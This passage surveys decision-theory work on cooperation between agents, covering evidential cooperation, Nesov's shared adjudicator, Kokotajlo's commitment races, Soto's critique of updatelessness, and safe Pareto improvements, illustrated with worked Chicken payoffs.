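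A common objection is that we know too little about what distant agents value. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, so our ignorance is no reason to serve only our own. This is fair, but a compromise between largely unknown values offers little guidance. Followers of causal decision theory have a more basic objection, which is that nothing they do here can affect what happens there.

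Even people who accept updateless decision theory may find that similar reasoning isn't enough for cooperation. The LessWrong writer SMK (2022) points out in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that real agents can only approximate an ideal theory, and each will take different shortcuts. If each agent considers only what its own calculation determines, it treats a partner with a slightly different calculation as independent, and both defect. They can still cooperate if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. A commenter thought SMK took the boundary between calculations too literally, since an agent can draw it wherever is useful for making decisions.

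*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats Oesterheld's idea, under a newer name, as a bargaining problem. Ordinary bargaining models fit it poorly because the parties are uncertain who their partners are. It is also a coalitional game, meaning that some of the agents can form a group and make a separate deal. A compromise for everyone may fail if a large group with similar values can do better alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research lists work up to 2025, but the institute doesn't currently prioritize the subject.

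### A shared adjudicator

Vladimir Nesov's suggestion requires less similarity. Two agents need only some common knowledge, facts that both know, that each knows the other knows, and so on. They can use these facts to build a third decision procedure, which Nesov calls an adjudicator, and let it influence what each of them does. If they both know how much influence they will give it, the adjudicator can take that into account.

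Suppose a paperclip maximizer lives where only lollipops are easy to make, and a lollipop maximizer lives where only paperclips are. If this is common knowledge, an adjudicator can recommend that each make what the other wants, without needing a full description of either agent's mind. Like an earlier self, the adjudicator works from less information than either agent has, but the agents build it deliberately instead of inheriting it. Nesov thinks different groups need different adjudicators, because each must use little enough information to suit all the group's members but enough to reach a decision in time.

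The agents still need a prior and a set of weights, and the adjudicator can use these only if they too are common knowledge. Each agent must also want to follow the adjudicator. An agent that expects to get more by making a demand may prefer to commit to that demand before anyone can consult an adjudicator.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could go wrong. Take the game of Chicken again, now with these payoffs:

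| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 0 each | Alice −1, Bob 1 |
| **Alice dares** | Alice 1, Bob −1 | −10 each |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he can either swerve and get −1 or drive straight and get −10, so he swerves and she gets 1. If she waits to see what he does, he can throw out his own wheel first and leave her with −1.

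Problems arise when both agents can commit before either finds out about the other. Suppose Alice gives probability p to Bob committing at the same moment, and expects that otherwise he will notice her commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth 1 − 11p to her. If she waits, she swerves if he has committed, and they both swerve if he hasn't, so waiting is worth −p. She should commit if p is below 1/10. If Bob's estimate for her is also below 1/10, he commits too, and each gets −10 even though both chose the best policy by their own priors.

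If Alice and Bob knew that they reasoned exactly alike, each would realize that committing meant a crash, so neither would commit. The race therefore mainly endangers agents who are too different, or too unsure of each other, for Oesterheld's argument to work.

The outcome of a race to commit depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on the time at which it commits. Since an agent can learn about a rival just by thinking, it may want to commit before it has thought much. Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. He resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, but he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

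Commitments can clash even when both sides are trying to be fair. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two agents who each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different bargaining rules. One uses the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose Bob can have 10 as long as Alice takes no more than 5, and each further unit she takes reduces his share by 2, up to a maximum of 10 for her. The Nash solution gives her 5 and him 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If Bob insists on the first and Alice on the second, no division satisfies both, and they fight.

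Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming, because they face pressure to commit early, before they have had time to become wise about commitments. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

### Soto's trade-off

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that updatelessness doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Letting your action depend on information can help you, but it can also let others exploit you. If Alice responds to what Bob does, she never crashes, but if Bob can predict this, he can drive straight and force her to swerve. If she ignores what he does, he can't force her to swerve this way, but they crash whenever he ignores her too.

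The same applies to what she learns by thinking about him, including general facts about game theory. Learning everything first and choosing later which facts to use won't help her, for the reason Soto gave when discussing updates on computations.

Some dependence is harmless, and Alice may be able to tell which kinds usually are. But Soto thinks no rule can settle this for agents with every possible prior. In the game above, a driver who puts the chance of a simultaneous commitment at 5% should commit, and one who puts it at 20% should wait. Two drivers who commit will crash, two who wait will both swerve, and a driver who commits will beat one who waits. All of these drivers are updateless, and their priors alone determine the outcome.

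The agents also have to decide before they know whether it is safe to learn more. An agent that freezes its prior too early may miss something important and be unable to correct the mistake. Soto compares this to risking too much on a single bet. An agent that always responds to what it learns is safer from disaster but may lose a little to everyone who exploits it. Soto leaves open which kind would last longer.

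Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this was not how he understood updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. In his view, it should never need to stay ignorant unless someone deliberately punishes it for learning and is worse off for doing so.

Soto agreed, and said that calling agents "scared" of information had been a simplification. An updateless agent can learn anything, but it must decide in advance whether and how each fact will affect its actions, and its prior may lead it to decide badly. Looking at Bob's car does not harm Alice, but she can still crash if she chose a policy of daring regardless of what she saw. Yudkowsky's point shows that she has no reason to look away, but not that she and Bob will choose compatible policies.

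Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would remove the difficulty. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of yourself. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

One reader proposed a compromise in which Alice sometimes dares even after seeing that Bob has committed. If she does so with a probability slightly above 1/11, Bob expects less than the 0 he would have got if both had swerved, so bullying her leaves him worse off. Against a committed Bob, Alice then expects about −1.8 instead of −1. Soto replied that Bob might have a policy of punishing people whose idea of fairness differed from his. Whether Alice's policy deters him or leads to conflict again depends on what each believed beforehand.

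Another reader concluded that the difficulty comes from game theory, because a problem with several players can't be reduced to a problem with one player. Soto broadly agreed, though he thinks practical remedies might make the difficulty much smaller.

### Making a clash less costly

One such remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how a game is played so that everyone does at least as well as they would have done without the change, however the original game would have gone. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider people who send representatives to play for them. The people can jointly tell their representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently from the people themselves.

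The last instruction matters because safer equipment can leave both sides worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob hire drivers to play Chicken for them and could supply padded cars, in which a crash gives each side a payoff of −2 instead of −10. In ordinary cars, if each driver dares one time in ten, neither can do better by changing, and each side expects −0.1. In padded cars, the drivers reach the same kind of balance by daring half the time, and this extra risk-taking lowers each side's expected payoff to −0.5.

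Alice and Bob can prevent this by telling the drivers to act as if a crash still had a payoff of −10. If the drivers then play as they would have in ordinary cars, every result is the same as before except that crashes do less damage. With each driver daring one time in ten, both sides now expect −0.02. Nobody has to predict how the drivers will play or agree on who should swerve. The argument assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way.

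Later work relaxes some of the requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise to give up certain actions, which the paper calls disarmament. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers players who have definite beliefs about one another, as Alice and Bob do when they estimate p. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who chooses which game others will play without knowing which of several stable outcomes they will reach.

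*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, applies the idea to commitment races. In its example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement could leave both demands in place and replace the resulting fight with a less destructive outcome.

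This helps only after the parties have failed to agree, and it doesn't settle how to divide the resource. Both parties also have to adopt compatible instructions, which is harder for strangers who can't talk. The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob don't hire bolder drivers because they expect a crash to be less harmful.
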